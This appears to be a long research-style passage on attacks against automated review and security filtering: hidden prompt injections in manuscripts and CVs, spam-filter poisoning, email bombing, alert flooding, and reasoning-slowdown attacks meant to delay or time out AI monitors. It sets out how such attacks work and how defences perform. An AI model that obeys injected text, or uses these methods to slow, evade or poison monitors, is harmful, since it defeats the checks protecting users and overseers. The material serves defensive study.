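A larger test has the same problem. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) gave 180 medical manuscripts to four commercial models, then added a hidden sentence asking for the opposite of each model's first recommendation. The models changed their recommendation in 608 of 720 cases (84 percent). But they had initially recommended accepting most manuscripts, so only 77 of the hidden sentences asked for acceptance, and 58 of those worked (75 percent).

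Tomazini and colleagues then told the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript. The overall rate fell only to 77 percent, and they conclude that warnings don't help much. However, of the 77 requests for acceptance, 31 worked after the warning, down from 58. A warning may therefore help more against requests for acceptance, which is what authors actually want, than the overall rate suggests, although 77 cases are few and one model, Claude Opus 4, accounts for almost half of the improvement. Noticing the hidden text didn't guarantee that a model would resist it. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3 reported the hidden sentence in 61 percent of the manuscripts but changed its recommendation in all but one.

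Models differ widely in how often a hidden instruction raises their review scores. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 898 papers, using a doctored font that showed people a harmless notice where software read an instruction. Of the papers that three Gemini models had originally scored below 8 out of 10, between 63 and 71 percent at each conference reached at least 8 once the instruction was added. The share was 67 percent overall for GPT-4o mini and under 2 percent for GPT-5.4. Newer models aren't automatically safer, since one of the vulnerable Gemini models came out two months after GPT-5.4.

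Li and colleagues also repeated the instruction up to nine times in papers they gave to one of the Gemini models, but this didn't reliably help. All the copies reached the model in the same way, so the extra ones didn't solve a delivery problem like the one the glasses sellers faced.

Specialised review systems are also vulnerable. In October 2026, *Beyond Imitation* reported that injected text strongly influenced every system it tested. One system detected the manipulation in 8 of 50 cases and treated most of those as serious ethical violations.

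### How conferences responded

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned of the hidden prompts in 2025, after it had decided which papers to accept. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls a hidden request for a favourable review scientific misconduct, even though the conference had banned reviewers from using language models to write reviews. It compares the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They didn't revoke the acceptances, because the conference was about a week away, but they reported the authors to the conference's board.

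The rules for 2026 are harsher. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the conference can reject all of an author's submissions if one contains a prompt injection, even if some co-authors did not know about it.

The organisers also hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, telling language models to include two particular phrases in the review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance. The phrases turned up in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. After a person checked every case, the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule.

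This is good evidence from outside the laboratory that text hidden in a PDF can reach a reviewer's model and affect the review the reviewer submits. It doesn't show that a request for acceptance would have worked as often, because reviewers can overlook two harmless phrases more easily than unearned praise. The 795 reviews came from people who hadn't removed the phrases, and some of them may barely have read what they submitted.

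Traps of this kind can also hurt honest authors. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that a reviewer, Sören Auer, found one and initially rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it. He reversed the rejection after he found hidden prompts in a second paper and saw other researchers discussing them.

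### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants hid text in CVs before employers used language models to read them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ, the oldest from 2019. Their detector flagged 2,030, or about 1 percent. More than 90 percent of these contained lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from the job posting, but no instructions. Such text could raise a CV's score in keyword-matching software, much as padding lowers an email's spam score.

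Kingery (2026), writing for Duke University in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, describes the whole 1 percent of CVs with hidden text as containing hidden instructions. The shares that Zhang and colleagues report imply that about 140 CVs, or one in 1,400, contained instructions. In the longer-running of their two collections, the proportion of CVs with any hidden text peaked at about 1.2 percent in 2024 and had fallen to 0.67 percent by late 2025. Kingery also reports a sevenfold rise in the number of such CVs between July 2024 and November 2025. The number could rise while the proportion fell because the total number of applications grew.

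The keywords are hard to catch by looking for commands. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, two general prompt-injection detectors found only 5 and 7 percent of the manipulated CVs. A third found 87 percent but flagged so many honest applicants that fewer than one flag in a hundred was correct. Zhang and colleagues' own detectors look for text that software can extract but a person can't see. *ResumeShield* (2026) includes the same two conditions in its description of the attack, because the text has to reach the model without alerting anyone who opens the file.

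Nobody knows how many of these applicants benefited. Zhang and colleagues deliberately didn't test the hidden text on live hiring systems and had no data on hiring decisions. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) describes an applicant who got an interview within a day of using hidden instructions, but says nobody can tell whether the instructions were the reason. The trick can also backfire. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* describes a chief executive who found about 1,500 characters of white text in an application for a legal and compliance job.

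*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which two models ranked ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When all ten were equally qualified, adding one sentence of praise to a single CV moved it up about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 but less than one with GPT-4o mini. Adding a direct order to prefer the applicant moved the CV up about four places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and about two with GPT-4o mini. The added text sometimes moved applicants above others with twice their experience.

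The advantage shrank as more applicants cheated, and with DeepSeek it almost vanished once about eight of the ten did. Only one applicant can rank first, but an advertisement checker can approve any number of advertisements, so one scammer's success needn't reduce the next one's chances.

### Who is harmed, and who looks again

If the glasses advertisement had got through, it would have harmed shoppers, who had no part in the review and couldn't tell that the review had failed. In peer review and hiring, much of the harm falls on competitors. Baxi and colleagues measured how many places an applicant gained in a list of ten, and each place gained moved another applicant down. Employers may also interview the wrong people, and readers may trust a weak paper because it passed review.

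A second human opinion is most likely in peer review, where the reviewer is supposed to read the paper, other reviewers usually judge it too, and somebody else makes the final decision. One manipulated review can therefore influence the decision but not determine it, unless several reviewers use models that follow the same hidden text. According to Kingery, a person makes the final screening decisions at hireEZ, but a recruiter who starts at the top of a ranked list may never open the CVs at the bottom. Unit 42 doesn't say whether a person would also have checked the glasses advertisement.

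Platforms, conferences and employers also get the chance to correct a mistake at different times. A platform can withdraw a scam advertisement when buyers complain, but some of them have already paid by then. A conference can search accepted papers for hidden text, as ICML did, and still decide that it is too late to reject them. An employer can reassess applicants at the interview, where someone who lied about their skills may struggle. An honest applicant who missed out on an interview because of them probably receives an ordinary rejection and has no reason to appeal.

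## Attacks that make a filter block good mail or bury a real alert

The job applicants and scam advertisers wanted a model to approve something it should have rejected. Other attackers want the opposite error, a false positive. A company bidding for a contract gains if the customer's filter blocks a rival's offer. A spammer gains if a filter blocks so much good mail that people switch it off. An intruder gains if false alarms keep analysts too busy to notice the real one.

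### How SpamBayes scores an email

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested the first two ideas on SpamBayes, a free filter that users had downloaded more than 700,000 times. The filter is old but simple enough that we can follow an attack through every step.

Like a naive Bayes filter, SpamBayes learns from labelled spam and labelled good mail, which specialists call ham. It gives each word *w* a score:

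score(*w*) = *N*<sub>H</sub> *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) / [ *N*<sub>H</sub> *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) + *N*<sub>S</sub> *N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*) ]

Here *N*<sub>S</sub> and *N*<sub>H</sub> are the numbers of spam and ham emails in the training set, and *N*<sub>S</sub>(*w*) and *N*<sub>H</sub>(*w*) are the numbers of each that contain the word *w*. Scores range from 0 for a word that appears only in ham to 1 for a word that appears only in spam. The filter then moves the scores of rare words towards a neutral value, because a score based on only two emails, for example, is unreliable.

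SpamBayes gives each new email a score between 0 and 1, using a statistical test to combine the scores of up to 150 of its most telling words. By default, it labels the email ham if the score is 0.15 or lower, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox. Nelson and colleagues consider labeling a good email "unsure" nearly as bad as blocking it, since users must search another folder for it or sort through a cluttered inbox.

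### Poisoning the training mail

Spam changes, so Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organisation would retrain its filter regularly, perhaps every week, on the mail its staff had received. An outsider can't label that mail, but can add to it by sending emails. Corrupting a model's training data this way is called data poisoning. The attack depends on the organisation correctly marking these emails as spam, because every word in them then looks more like a sign of spam.

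Suppose a customer has trained SpamBayes on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails. A dishonest bidder sends 100 spam emails, each containing the words "tender" and "meeting" and the name of a rival, Northgate. The numbers below are invented. The neutral value is 0.5 and has the weight of one email.

| Word | Spam emails with it | Ham emails with it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | 0 | 20 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
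| tender | 10 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| meeting | 250 | 1,500 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

If the filter scored Northgate's offer on these three words alone, the message score would rise from 0.005 to 0.44 and the label would change from ham to unsure. The rival's name causes most of the increase because few good emails contained it before the attack. The score for "meeting" barely changes because 1,500 good emails contained that word.

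Nelson and colleagues call this a focused attack. They tested it on 20 random good emails from a public collection, using a filter trained on 5,000 messages. With 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed 30 percent of the target email's words changed its label 60 percent of the time. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter mislabelled the target 32 percent of the time. These results come from a small sample. Still, guessing 30 percent of the words in a business offer doesn't seem hard, particularly if the offers follow a template.

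An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail can put as many words as possible in the attack emails, which Nelson and colleagues call a dictionary attack. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. When the Usenet emails made up 1 percent of a training set of about 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36 percent of good mail. Many people would turn off such a filter, and ordinary spam would then reach them.

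The attack was less subtle than the 1 percent figure suggests, because that figure counts messages and the attack emails were very long. At 2 percent of the training set, the Usenet emails contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. A simple limit on the length of training emails might have stopped the attack, although Nelson and colleagues expected that attackers could adapt to such checks. The researchers ran their experiments on stored mail, not on any organisation's live filter.

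### Two defences and what they cost

The first defence tests each email before the filter learns from it. It trains small filters with and without the email, then compares how many messages they get wrong. If the email causes too many extra errors, the defence leaves it out of the training set. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary attack email without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. However, it requires several extra rounds of training for each incoming email. It also failed against focused attacks, because an email written to block next week's offer from Northgate may not noticeably increase errors on the mail the organisation already has.

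The second defence moves the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and good mail, so spam may still score higher than good mail. The defence trains a filter on half the available mail, scores the other half and sets new thresholds that separate spam from good mail. With these thresholds, SpamBayes never labelled good mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it unsure. But it labelled almost all the spam unsure, even when attack emails made up only 1 percent of the training set, so users would have lost most of the benefit of having a filter.

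*A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) later reported some success with a filter that could learn two kinds of spam. The filter put almost all the poisoned emails in the second kind, so they hardly affected what it learned about ordinary spam. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) notes in its review of the SpamBayes work that focused attacks remained harder to defend against.

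### Burying a warning under genuine mail

An attacker can also hide a message without changing its label, by flooding the inbox with other mail. In email bombing, the attacker enters the victim's address into the sign-up forms of hundreds or thousands of newsletters, shops and online services, which all send confirmations. In *Subscription Bombing*, Payer and Wüest (2026) analysed 24 such floods that hit customers of a European email security company in late 2024. The average flood brought 1,516 emails an hour to people who normally received fewer than ten. The attackers mostly targeted managers, and half of the floods came on a Friday.

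The emails in the flood come from real companies, usually pass the checks on the sender's identity and contain nothing malicious. Payer and Wüest closely examined the case of two managers at one company, who received 1,718 emails between them. Microsoft's filter rated more than 70 percent of these as not spam. Those ratings are arguably correct, since a welcome message from a cookery website is what it appears to be. The emails are harmful only together, and a filter that classifies each one separately has no label for a harmful group.

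According to *Week 6* (2026), a notice from the Swiss government's cyber security centre (NCSC), attackers have in many cases already broken into the victim's account at a bank or shop and made a transaction, and the flood of email hides the bank or shop's warning. *How to Deal With an Email Bomb Attack*, written by a victim, describes a fraudulent flight booking for $442.85. The payment confirmation arrived at 9:08 a.m. and went to the spam folder. The flood began about three minutes later, and the booking confirmation arrived in the first wave.

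When an attacker buries an alert under unwanted email, the victim has the alert but doesn't know it, so the warning is delayed until somebody finds the right email. Payer and Wüest estimate that clearing 1,000 unwanted emails takes 113 minutes if the victim deletes 800 at one second each and spends 30 seconds unsubscribing from each of the rest. The attacker can buy 1,000 emails for as little as a dollar. Deleting everything at once is quicker, but it also deletes the alert. NCSC advises victims to search first for words such as "payment" and "password", and to check their bank accounts directly.

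### When the flood is an introduction

Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) describes a second use for these floods. Attackers now often follow the flood with a call or chat message on Microsoft Teams, posing as the company's IT support. They offer to fix the spam problem and persuade the victim to install software that gives them control of the computer. Black Hills Information Security's *Free Tenants, Fake Help Desks* (2026) calls the flood "a denial of service against the person's judgement".

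For about eight weeks in mid-2026, the company watched one attacker try this on an organisation it monitors. Whenever the defenders blocked the attacker's accounts, new ones appeared. By the end, the attacker was using free trial accounts in Microsoft's own cloud, so replacing them cost nothing. Employees reported the contacts, and the attacker never got in.

Black Hills also saw the technique succeed elsewhere. Two and a half minutes after the first chat message, while the inbox was still filling, the victim pasted a command that ran the attacker's code. After 65 minutes the attacker was exploring the company's network, and after 17 hours the defenders confirmed that the account was compromised. Microsoft's alert data marked the sender of the first message as suspicious, but somebody would have had to act within two and a half minutes to stop the victim from running the command. Monitoring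 software on the workstation detected the command when it ran.

Microsoft now tries to detect the flood as a whole. Its filter tracks the volume of mail from different sources over time and moves the flood to the junk folder, according to UrjaGandhi (2025) in *Protection Against Email Bombs with Microsoft Defender for Office 365*. In the first weeks it caught 20,000 to 30,000 emails a day, aimed at 200 to 300 users. The filter has to be selective, because junking all unfamiliar mail during a flood would hide the bank's warning just as the flood does. It leaves mail from senders on the user's safe list in the inbox, which helps if the bank is on that list.

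birchj (2025), in *Protection against multi-modal attacks with Microsoft Defender*, announced an alert for a suspicious Teams contact that follows a flood. One customer complained under UrjaGandhi's post that this kind of alert had arrived eight hours after the attack. A single complaint doesn't tell us how long the alert usually takes, but eight hours is far too long against an attacker who needs less than three minutes.

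Attackers still pose as help desks. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that malicious Teams calls had reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June, but it doesn't say how many followed an email flood. Fortra's *Mail Bombing as a Pretext*, from November 2026, describes attackers who contact victims as mail volume peaks.

### How a queue of alerts delays the real one

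Too many alerts can overwhelm security teams in the same way. A large organisation usually has a security operations centre, where analysts review alerts from all its monitors. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites more than 17,000 alerts a week for a typical centre, or about 100 an hour, with over half of them false positives. *SherAgent* (2026) found that an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert. If every alert took 15 minutes, the centre would need 25 analysts on duty day and night.

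A smaller invented team shows what a flood does. Five analysts each close four alerts an hour, so the team can close 20. It normally receives 18. An attacker then triggers 42 extra alerts an hour, perhaps by making many noisy but pointless attempts to break in. If the team handles alerts in order of arrival, a real alert that arrives *t* hours into the flood has to wait

wait = (*λ* − *μ*) × *t* / *μ*

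where *λ* is the number of alerts that arrive each hour, now 60, and *μ* is the number the team can close, 20.

| Real alert arrives | Alerts ahead of it | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour into the flood | 40 | 2 hours |
| 3 hours into the flood | 120 | 6 hours |
| 6 hours into the flood | 240 | 12 hours |

If the attacker stops the flood after three hours, the team still has 120 alerts and can reduce the backlog by only two an hour, so it needs another 60 hours to catch up. An intruder could wait until the flood ends and still have hours before anyone looks at the alert the intrusion triggers.

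A smaller flood can also work. In the standard model of a single queue with random arrivals, the average time from an alert's arrival to its closure is 1 / (*μ* − *λ*) hours, where *μ* is the number of alerts the team can close per hour and *λ* is the number it receives. If a team can close 20 alerts an hour and receives 18, the average is half an hour. One extra alert an hour doubles the average to an hour, and at 19.8 alerts an hour it reaches five hours. An attacker who knows that a team is close to its limit can therefore cause long delays without doing anything conspicuous.

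Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, report that overloaded analysts skim by severity, rely too much on the severity scores their tools assign, and write rules that suppress whole classes of alerts. Sorting by severity helps if the false alarms look minor, but an attacker would presumably try to trigger serious-looking ones. A suppression rule is worse than a long queue because nobody will ever see a real alert in the suppressed class. Black Hills warns against silencing alerts about email bombing for this reason. None of the emails is malicious, so the alert looks useless, but it may be the only warning that an attacker posing as the help desk is about to call.

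There is little evidence that attackers deliberately flood security teams with false alerts, as opposed to flooding mailboxes, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue gives this technique its lowest maturity rating. Even without such an attack, routine false alarms may already make real alerts hard to find. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one security operations centre where about 0.01 percent of daily alerts were linked to real attacks.

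### Whether AI triage helps

Language models can triage security alerts, deciding whether to close each one or pass it to a person. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested this on 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a staged attack. The model received one alert at a time and could search the recorded activity around it for evidence. Across five common ways of organising the investigation, it wrongly dismissed 40 to 70 percent of the attack alerts. Often it searched, found nothing and treated the empty result as proof that the alert was harmless. When asked to review its own decisions, the model corrected 16 errors and introduced 79.

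Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among three agents. One proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it on. This design missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts. At that rate, the five analysts in the example would receive 11 alerts an hour during the flood instead of 60, and the queue would disappear.

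But the rate depends on which alerts are in the flood. Attack alerts made up 18 percent of the test, and the system passed on nearly all of them and little else. If an attacker fills the queue with real but unimportant attacks, even a system that works perfectly will pass them all on. In the staged attack, for example, 220 of the 225 alerts came from noisy scans of a website, and only two came from the more dangerous step in which the intruder gained extra privileges on a machine. An analyst who spent 15 minutes on each alert would need 56 hours to review all 225. Software that groups related alerts could shorten this considerably, but it would have to keep the two important alerts visible.

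Tsegai and colleagues scored the system one alert at a time, so their results don't show how it would handle a sudden surge. An organisation can run more copies of it, but each investigation uses computing time and costs money. An attacker might also try to slow the model. Ndichu and colleagues list resistance to deliberate attacks among the persistent gaps in research on AI alert screening.

Some triage systems also learn from analysts' decisions. *CORTEX* (2025) describes an earlier system, AACT, that imitates analysts' actions and closes alerts it classifies as benign. If a flood of alerts drives analysts to close certain alerts unread, a system trained on those decisions could learn to close them too. Much like the dishonest bidder, the attacker would then have poisoned the training data, in this case teaching the system to treat a real warning as harmless.

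## Emails that ask an AI analyst to reason for too long

A language model takes longer to process some emails than others, and senders can influence how long through the text they include. In August 2025, a phishing email circulated with hidden text that apparently tried to exploit this. An analyst called Anurag published the original analysis on 24 August, and OffSeq's *New Gmail Phishing Scam Uses AI-Style Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* links to it.

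The email's subject line was "Login Expiry Notice", followed by the date 20 August 2025 and a time. It posed as a message from Gmail, warned recipients that their password was about to expire and urged them to confirm their login details. Cyber Security News' *New Gmail Phishing Attack Uses AI Prompt Injection to Evade Detection* describes how the rest of the attack worked.

The attackers sent the email through SendGrid, a mailing service. It passed the SPF and DKIM checks but failed DMARC, which also checks that the authenticated domain matches the sender address shown to the recipient. The link went first to a genuine address in Microsoft's Dynamics marketing service and from there to the attackers' site. Visitors had to solve a CAPTCHA, a test to block automated scanners, before they reached a fake Gmail login page. The page looked up each visitor's location and contacted another server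 to help tell people from bots. Red Hot Cyber's *AI Phishing is here! ChatGPT, click here now to avoid losing access!* (2025) adds that the page showed a fake two-factor login error, which kept victims there longer and got the attackers more data.

Most of the login notice's techniques had been used before, but it added the hidden text. TechNadu's *Gmail Voicemail Phishing Scam Uses Malicious CAPTCHA on Fake Websites* describes an earlier campaign that used a fake voicemail notice, a Microsoft Dynamics link and a CAPTCHA on the same attackers' domain.

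Many emails contain the same message twice, once with formatting and once as plain text. Mail programs usually display the formatted version, but a security tool may read both. Apostol explains that the attackers put their text in the plain-text part. They instructed any model that read it to reason in as many layers as possible and to consider at least ten different viewpoints. None of the accounts mentions a request for a "safe" label.

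According to Cyber Security News, the text could cause a wrong label, delay an alert or let the email through the defences entirely if it worked. Red Hot Cyber also mentions delays and false negatives. But no source shows that the text delayed a real filter, and none names an affected product or compares processing times with and without the text. The email reached inboxes, but both publications attribute this to how the attackers sent it. That explanation is incomplete, because a failed DMARC check should count against an email, although the receiving system may still deliver it.

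### Other explanations for the hidden text

Anurag thought the text strongly suggested prompt injection, but wrote that it could also be "obfuscation noise or even a false flag".

If the chatbot instructions were noise, they may have been padding, like the newsletter text and novel extracts in other phishing emails. They don't look much like business mail, but a filter that scores individual words might not detect the difference.

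A false flag would mean that somebody planted the text to mislead investigators. Red Hot Cyber notes that the attackers could have forged other clues in this case. The registration record for their domain gives contact details in Pakistan, and some of the web addresses contain Hindi or Urdu words, including the word for "tomato".

The attackers may also have copied the text without thinking much about it. According to Red Hot Cyber, it included "optimized summarization", which wouldn't obviously help cause a delay but would make sense in a general prompt for getting more thorough answers from a chatbot.

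Delay is still a plausible aim, since working through ten viewpoints probably slows a model down. But it would be an unusual one, because almost all the prompt injection that Scholten and Filar saw was meant to get a benign verdict. It might also backfire, because a model that reasons longer about a fake login notice has more chances to detect what is wrong with it.

### Why more reasoning takes more time

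Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model can take in a whole email in one step, but it generates its output one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. A reasoning model generates a series of reasoning tokens, often invisible to the user, before it generates the answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of one request as

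cost ≈ *κ* × (*L*<sub>in</sub> + *L*<sub>reasoning</sub> + *L*<sub>answer</sub>)

where each *L* is a number of tokens and *κ* is the average cost of processing one token. The waiting time depends mainly on the last two terms. If a model generates 100 tokens a second, an email that needs 800 tokens of reasoning and answer takes 8 seconds. One that needs 6,800 takes 68 seconds.

Long reasoning takes somewhat more time than this formula predicts, because the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. After a 1,000-token email, generating 500 tokens takes about 625,000 comparisons, and generating 5,000 takes about 17.5 million, or 28 times as many. The rest of the calculation grows more slowly, so the total time rises less than 28-fold.

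An attacker who writes only the email can still add thousands of reasoning tokens with a few extra sentences. We don't know whether the sentences in the login notice did so, because the available measurements come from laboratory attacks that researchers designed much more carefully.

### OverThink: slower answers that are mostly still correct

In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) studied models that answer questions using outside material, such as a Wikipedia article. They hid a time-consuming puzzle in the material and tried to make the model solve it without mentioning it in the answer. The user would then receive a normal answer and have no reason to suspect an attack.

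They tested the simplest version of the attack on nine models. The table shows the results for five of them on 100 factual questions.

| Model | Reasoning tokens, normal | Reasoning tokens, attacked | Correct, normal | Correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 91% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 76% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 84% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 | 89% | 87% |
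| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 78% | 83% |

The largest increase that Kumar and colleagues report is 46-fold, for o1 on another set of questions. This is mainly because the questions were easy. o1 used only 160 reasoning tokens on them without the attack and 7,440 with it, about as many as in the table. Across all five tasks, the attack added between 6,400 and 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning. For a security monitor, the number of added tokens is more useful than the multiple, because a model that already reasons at length about every email would slow down by a smaller factor.

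Kumar and colleagues conclude that the attack preserves accuracy, which is roughly right for the two sets of factual questions. On three harder tasks, which required the models to combine clues from a long story, accuracy fell in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task. Across all 27, it fell by an average of about three percentage points. A monitor that behaved like this would usually still reach the correct verdict, but late, and would occasionally get it wrong.

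Setting o1 to its lowest reasoning effort only partly limited the attack, which still raised the number of reasoning tokens from 350 to 4,940, a 14-fold increase. This was about half the number used under attack at the highest setting, but far more than the model normally used at any setting.

Newer models weren't more resistant. In a comparison that Kumar and colleagues added in a later revision, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, generated 3,900 tokens under attack, while Claude 3.7 generated 1,710. The researchers suggest that better reasoning leads models to spend more effort on the puzzle.

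### ReasoningBomb: short questions with very long answers

Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that other models would take a very long time to answer. They sent these puzzles directly to ten models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, instead of hiding them in other material. The most effective set produced an average of 18,759 tokens of reasoning and answer, compared with 1,158 for simple factual questions, 4,267 for trickier everyday questions and 11,926 for problems from a mathematics competition. The puzzles therefore produced only about 1.6 times as many tokens as the competition problems.

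Liu and colleagues also timed a mid-sized reasoning model, running on a server with eight specialised processors, on seven puzzles of increasing strength. The model took 23 seconds on the weakest puzzle and 191 seconds on the strongest.

The experiment doesn't show whether a monitor's verdict would stay correct, because the puzzle was the model's whole task and there was no separate question for it to get wrong. Kumar and colleagues compared ReasoningBomb with their own attack on o1, in their own setting, where the model had another question to answer. ReasoningBomb increased reasoning tokens by only 12 percent and reduced accuracy from 100 to 80 percent, while their attack increased reasoning tokens more than 14-fold without reducing accuracy. Researchers may not get the best results from a rival attack when they compare it with their own. Still, it makes sense that a puzzle designed to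 be the model's main task would work less well when hidden in something else.

A mail filter's model has a narrower task than the models in either experiment: it has to judge the email, and it may treat a puzzle in the text as another odd feature of the message. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that six earlier slowing attacks had almost no effect on language models that check AI agents' actions, but that other attacks can slow these models greatly. A monitor's narrow task therefore offers some protection against simple attempts such as the login notice, but not against every attack.

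### When a late verdict becomes no verdict

Software that calls a language model usually sets a time limit so that one slow request can't delay the others. What an attacker gains by slowing the model depends largely on this limit and on what the system does with mail while it waits for the model.

A hypothetical monitor generates 100 tokens a second and normally needs 8 seconds per email. An attacker hides text in a phishing email that makes the monitor generate 6,000 extra reasoning tokens, slightly fewer than OverThink added to o1's reasoning. The monitor still correctly concludes that the email is phishing, but now needs 68 seconds to do so.

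| How the system is set up | What happens to the email |
|---|---|
| Holds mail until the verdict, no time limit | Goes to quarantine after 68 seconds |
| Delivers mail first and removes it later, no time limit | Stays in the inbox for 68 seconds instead of 8 |
| Holds mail, 30-second limit, fails open | Reaches the inbox after 30 seconds, with no verdict |
| Holds mail, 30-second limit, fails closed | Waits in quarantine until somebody reviews it |

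In the earlier payroll example, 150 of the 500 victims clicked in the first hour. If those clicks come at a steady rate, an extra minute in the inbox gives the attacker two or three more victims. If the monitor times out and fails open, the attacker gets all 500 unless something else stops the emails. Delay therefore helps the attacker very little unless it pushes the model past a limit and the system then delivers the email without a verdict.

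With a 30-second limit, the model that Liu and colleagues timed would have answered the weakest puzzle in time but not the strongest. But neither they nor Kumar and colleagues tested a mail filter, so no experiment cited here shows that slowing a model gets an email delivered.

Delays can also accumulate, as they do when analysts have too many alerts to review. If all 10,000 payroll emails contain the hidden text, the model takes 189 hours to process them instead of 22. Fifty copies of the model running in parallel would finish in 3 hours and 47 minutes instead of 27 minutes. If the system delivers mail before analyzing it, some of the emails would sit unchecked in inboxes from 9 a.m. until nearly 1 p.m. Other people's mail would wait in the same queue, and some of it might time out as well.

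Liu and colleagues simulated this kind of overload. When one request in ten was malicious, those requests took up 64 percent of the computing time and roughly halved the number of ordinary requests the system could process. This happened even though the system limited each response to about 32,000 tokens. A mail filter could reduce the problem by examining only one copy of each email, but attackers can vary the text to make copies harder to recognise.

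### An intrusion detector that fell behind in 2006

Kumar and colleagues took inspiration from algorithmic complexity attacks, in which a small input forces a program to do as much work as possible. In *Backtracking Algorithmic Complexity Attacks Against a NIDS* (2006), Smith, Estan and Jha used one against Snort, a popular program that examines network traffic for signs of intrusion.

Snort compares each packet of data with a set of rules, and a rule can have several conditions. When one condition failed, Snort went back and tried other ways of satisfying the earlier ones. Smith, Estan and Jha constructed packets that made it do this repeatedly. These packets took up to 1.5 million times as long to inspect as normal ones.

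An intrusion detector often inspects a copy of the traffic, so the original goes through without waiting for the result. When Snort fell behind, packets passed uninspected, and an intruder could send the real attack among them. An attacker needed only 4 kilobits a second to keep Snort disabled, less than a tenth of what an old dial-up modem could carry.

Smith, Estan and Jha also remedied the slowdown by changing Snort to store the results of earlier comparisons and reuse them. The slowest packets then took no more than about ten times as long as normal ones, and Snort detected every intrusion in their test. The change was safe because it skipped only repeated work, which couldn't alter the verdict. A language model's reasoning is harder to shorten because nobody knows in advance which part the verdict will depend on.

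### Keeping the text out and limiting the damage

The simplest defence against the login notice would be to compare the email's plain-text and formatted versions. If the plain-text version has several extra sentences, the filter can withhold them from the model and treat the difference as a warning sign. This doesn't help if the attacker puts the text where the recipient can see it, for example below a long blank space.

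Kumar and colleagues also tried more general ways of keeping the puzzle from the model. Three tools that screen text for prompt injection or unsafe content flagged none of their attacks, perhaps because a puzzle contains nothing forbidden. Using another model to remove irrelevant text stopped the slowdown when the puzzle was closely tied to the surrounding article, but roughly halved accuracy. With a more generic puzzle, the slowdown remained and all the answers were wrong. Paraphrasing the article worked better, bringing reasoning down to between half and one and a half times the normal amount, although accuracy fell from 60 percent to 40 or 50. Paraphrasing seems a poor fit for mail filtering, because a phishing email's exact wording and links are part of the evidence.

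An operator can restrict the computation spent on each email by limiting reasoning tokens. Kumar and colleagues suggest basing the limit on the part of the task that the attacker can't change. This should be easy for a mail filter, because the question is always whether the email is harmful. If nearly all emails need fewer than 1,500 tokens, the operator could set the limit at 2,000, and the imaginary monitor would then spend at most 20 seconds on any email. The limit has to be close to normal use to make much difference, as the simulation with 32,000 tokens showed. But a strict limit can cut off the reasoning about a complicated but legitimate email. The model may then return an incomplete or empty answer, so the system needs a rule for emails without a verdict.

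A time limit covers every cause of delay, including a slow network or an unusually long email, but whether a message reaches it also depends on how busy the system is. During a flood of slow emails, an ordinary message that needs only 8 seconds of processing may spend 25 seconds in the queue and time out too. A token limit is unaffected by how busy the system is. Operators therefore have good reason to use both, and to investigate when many emails suddenly reach either limit.

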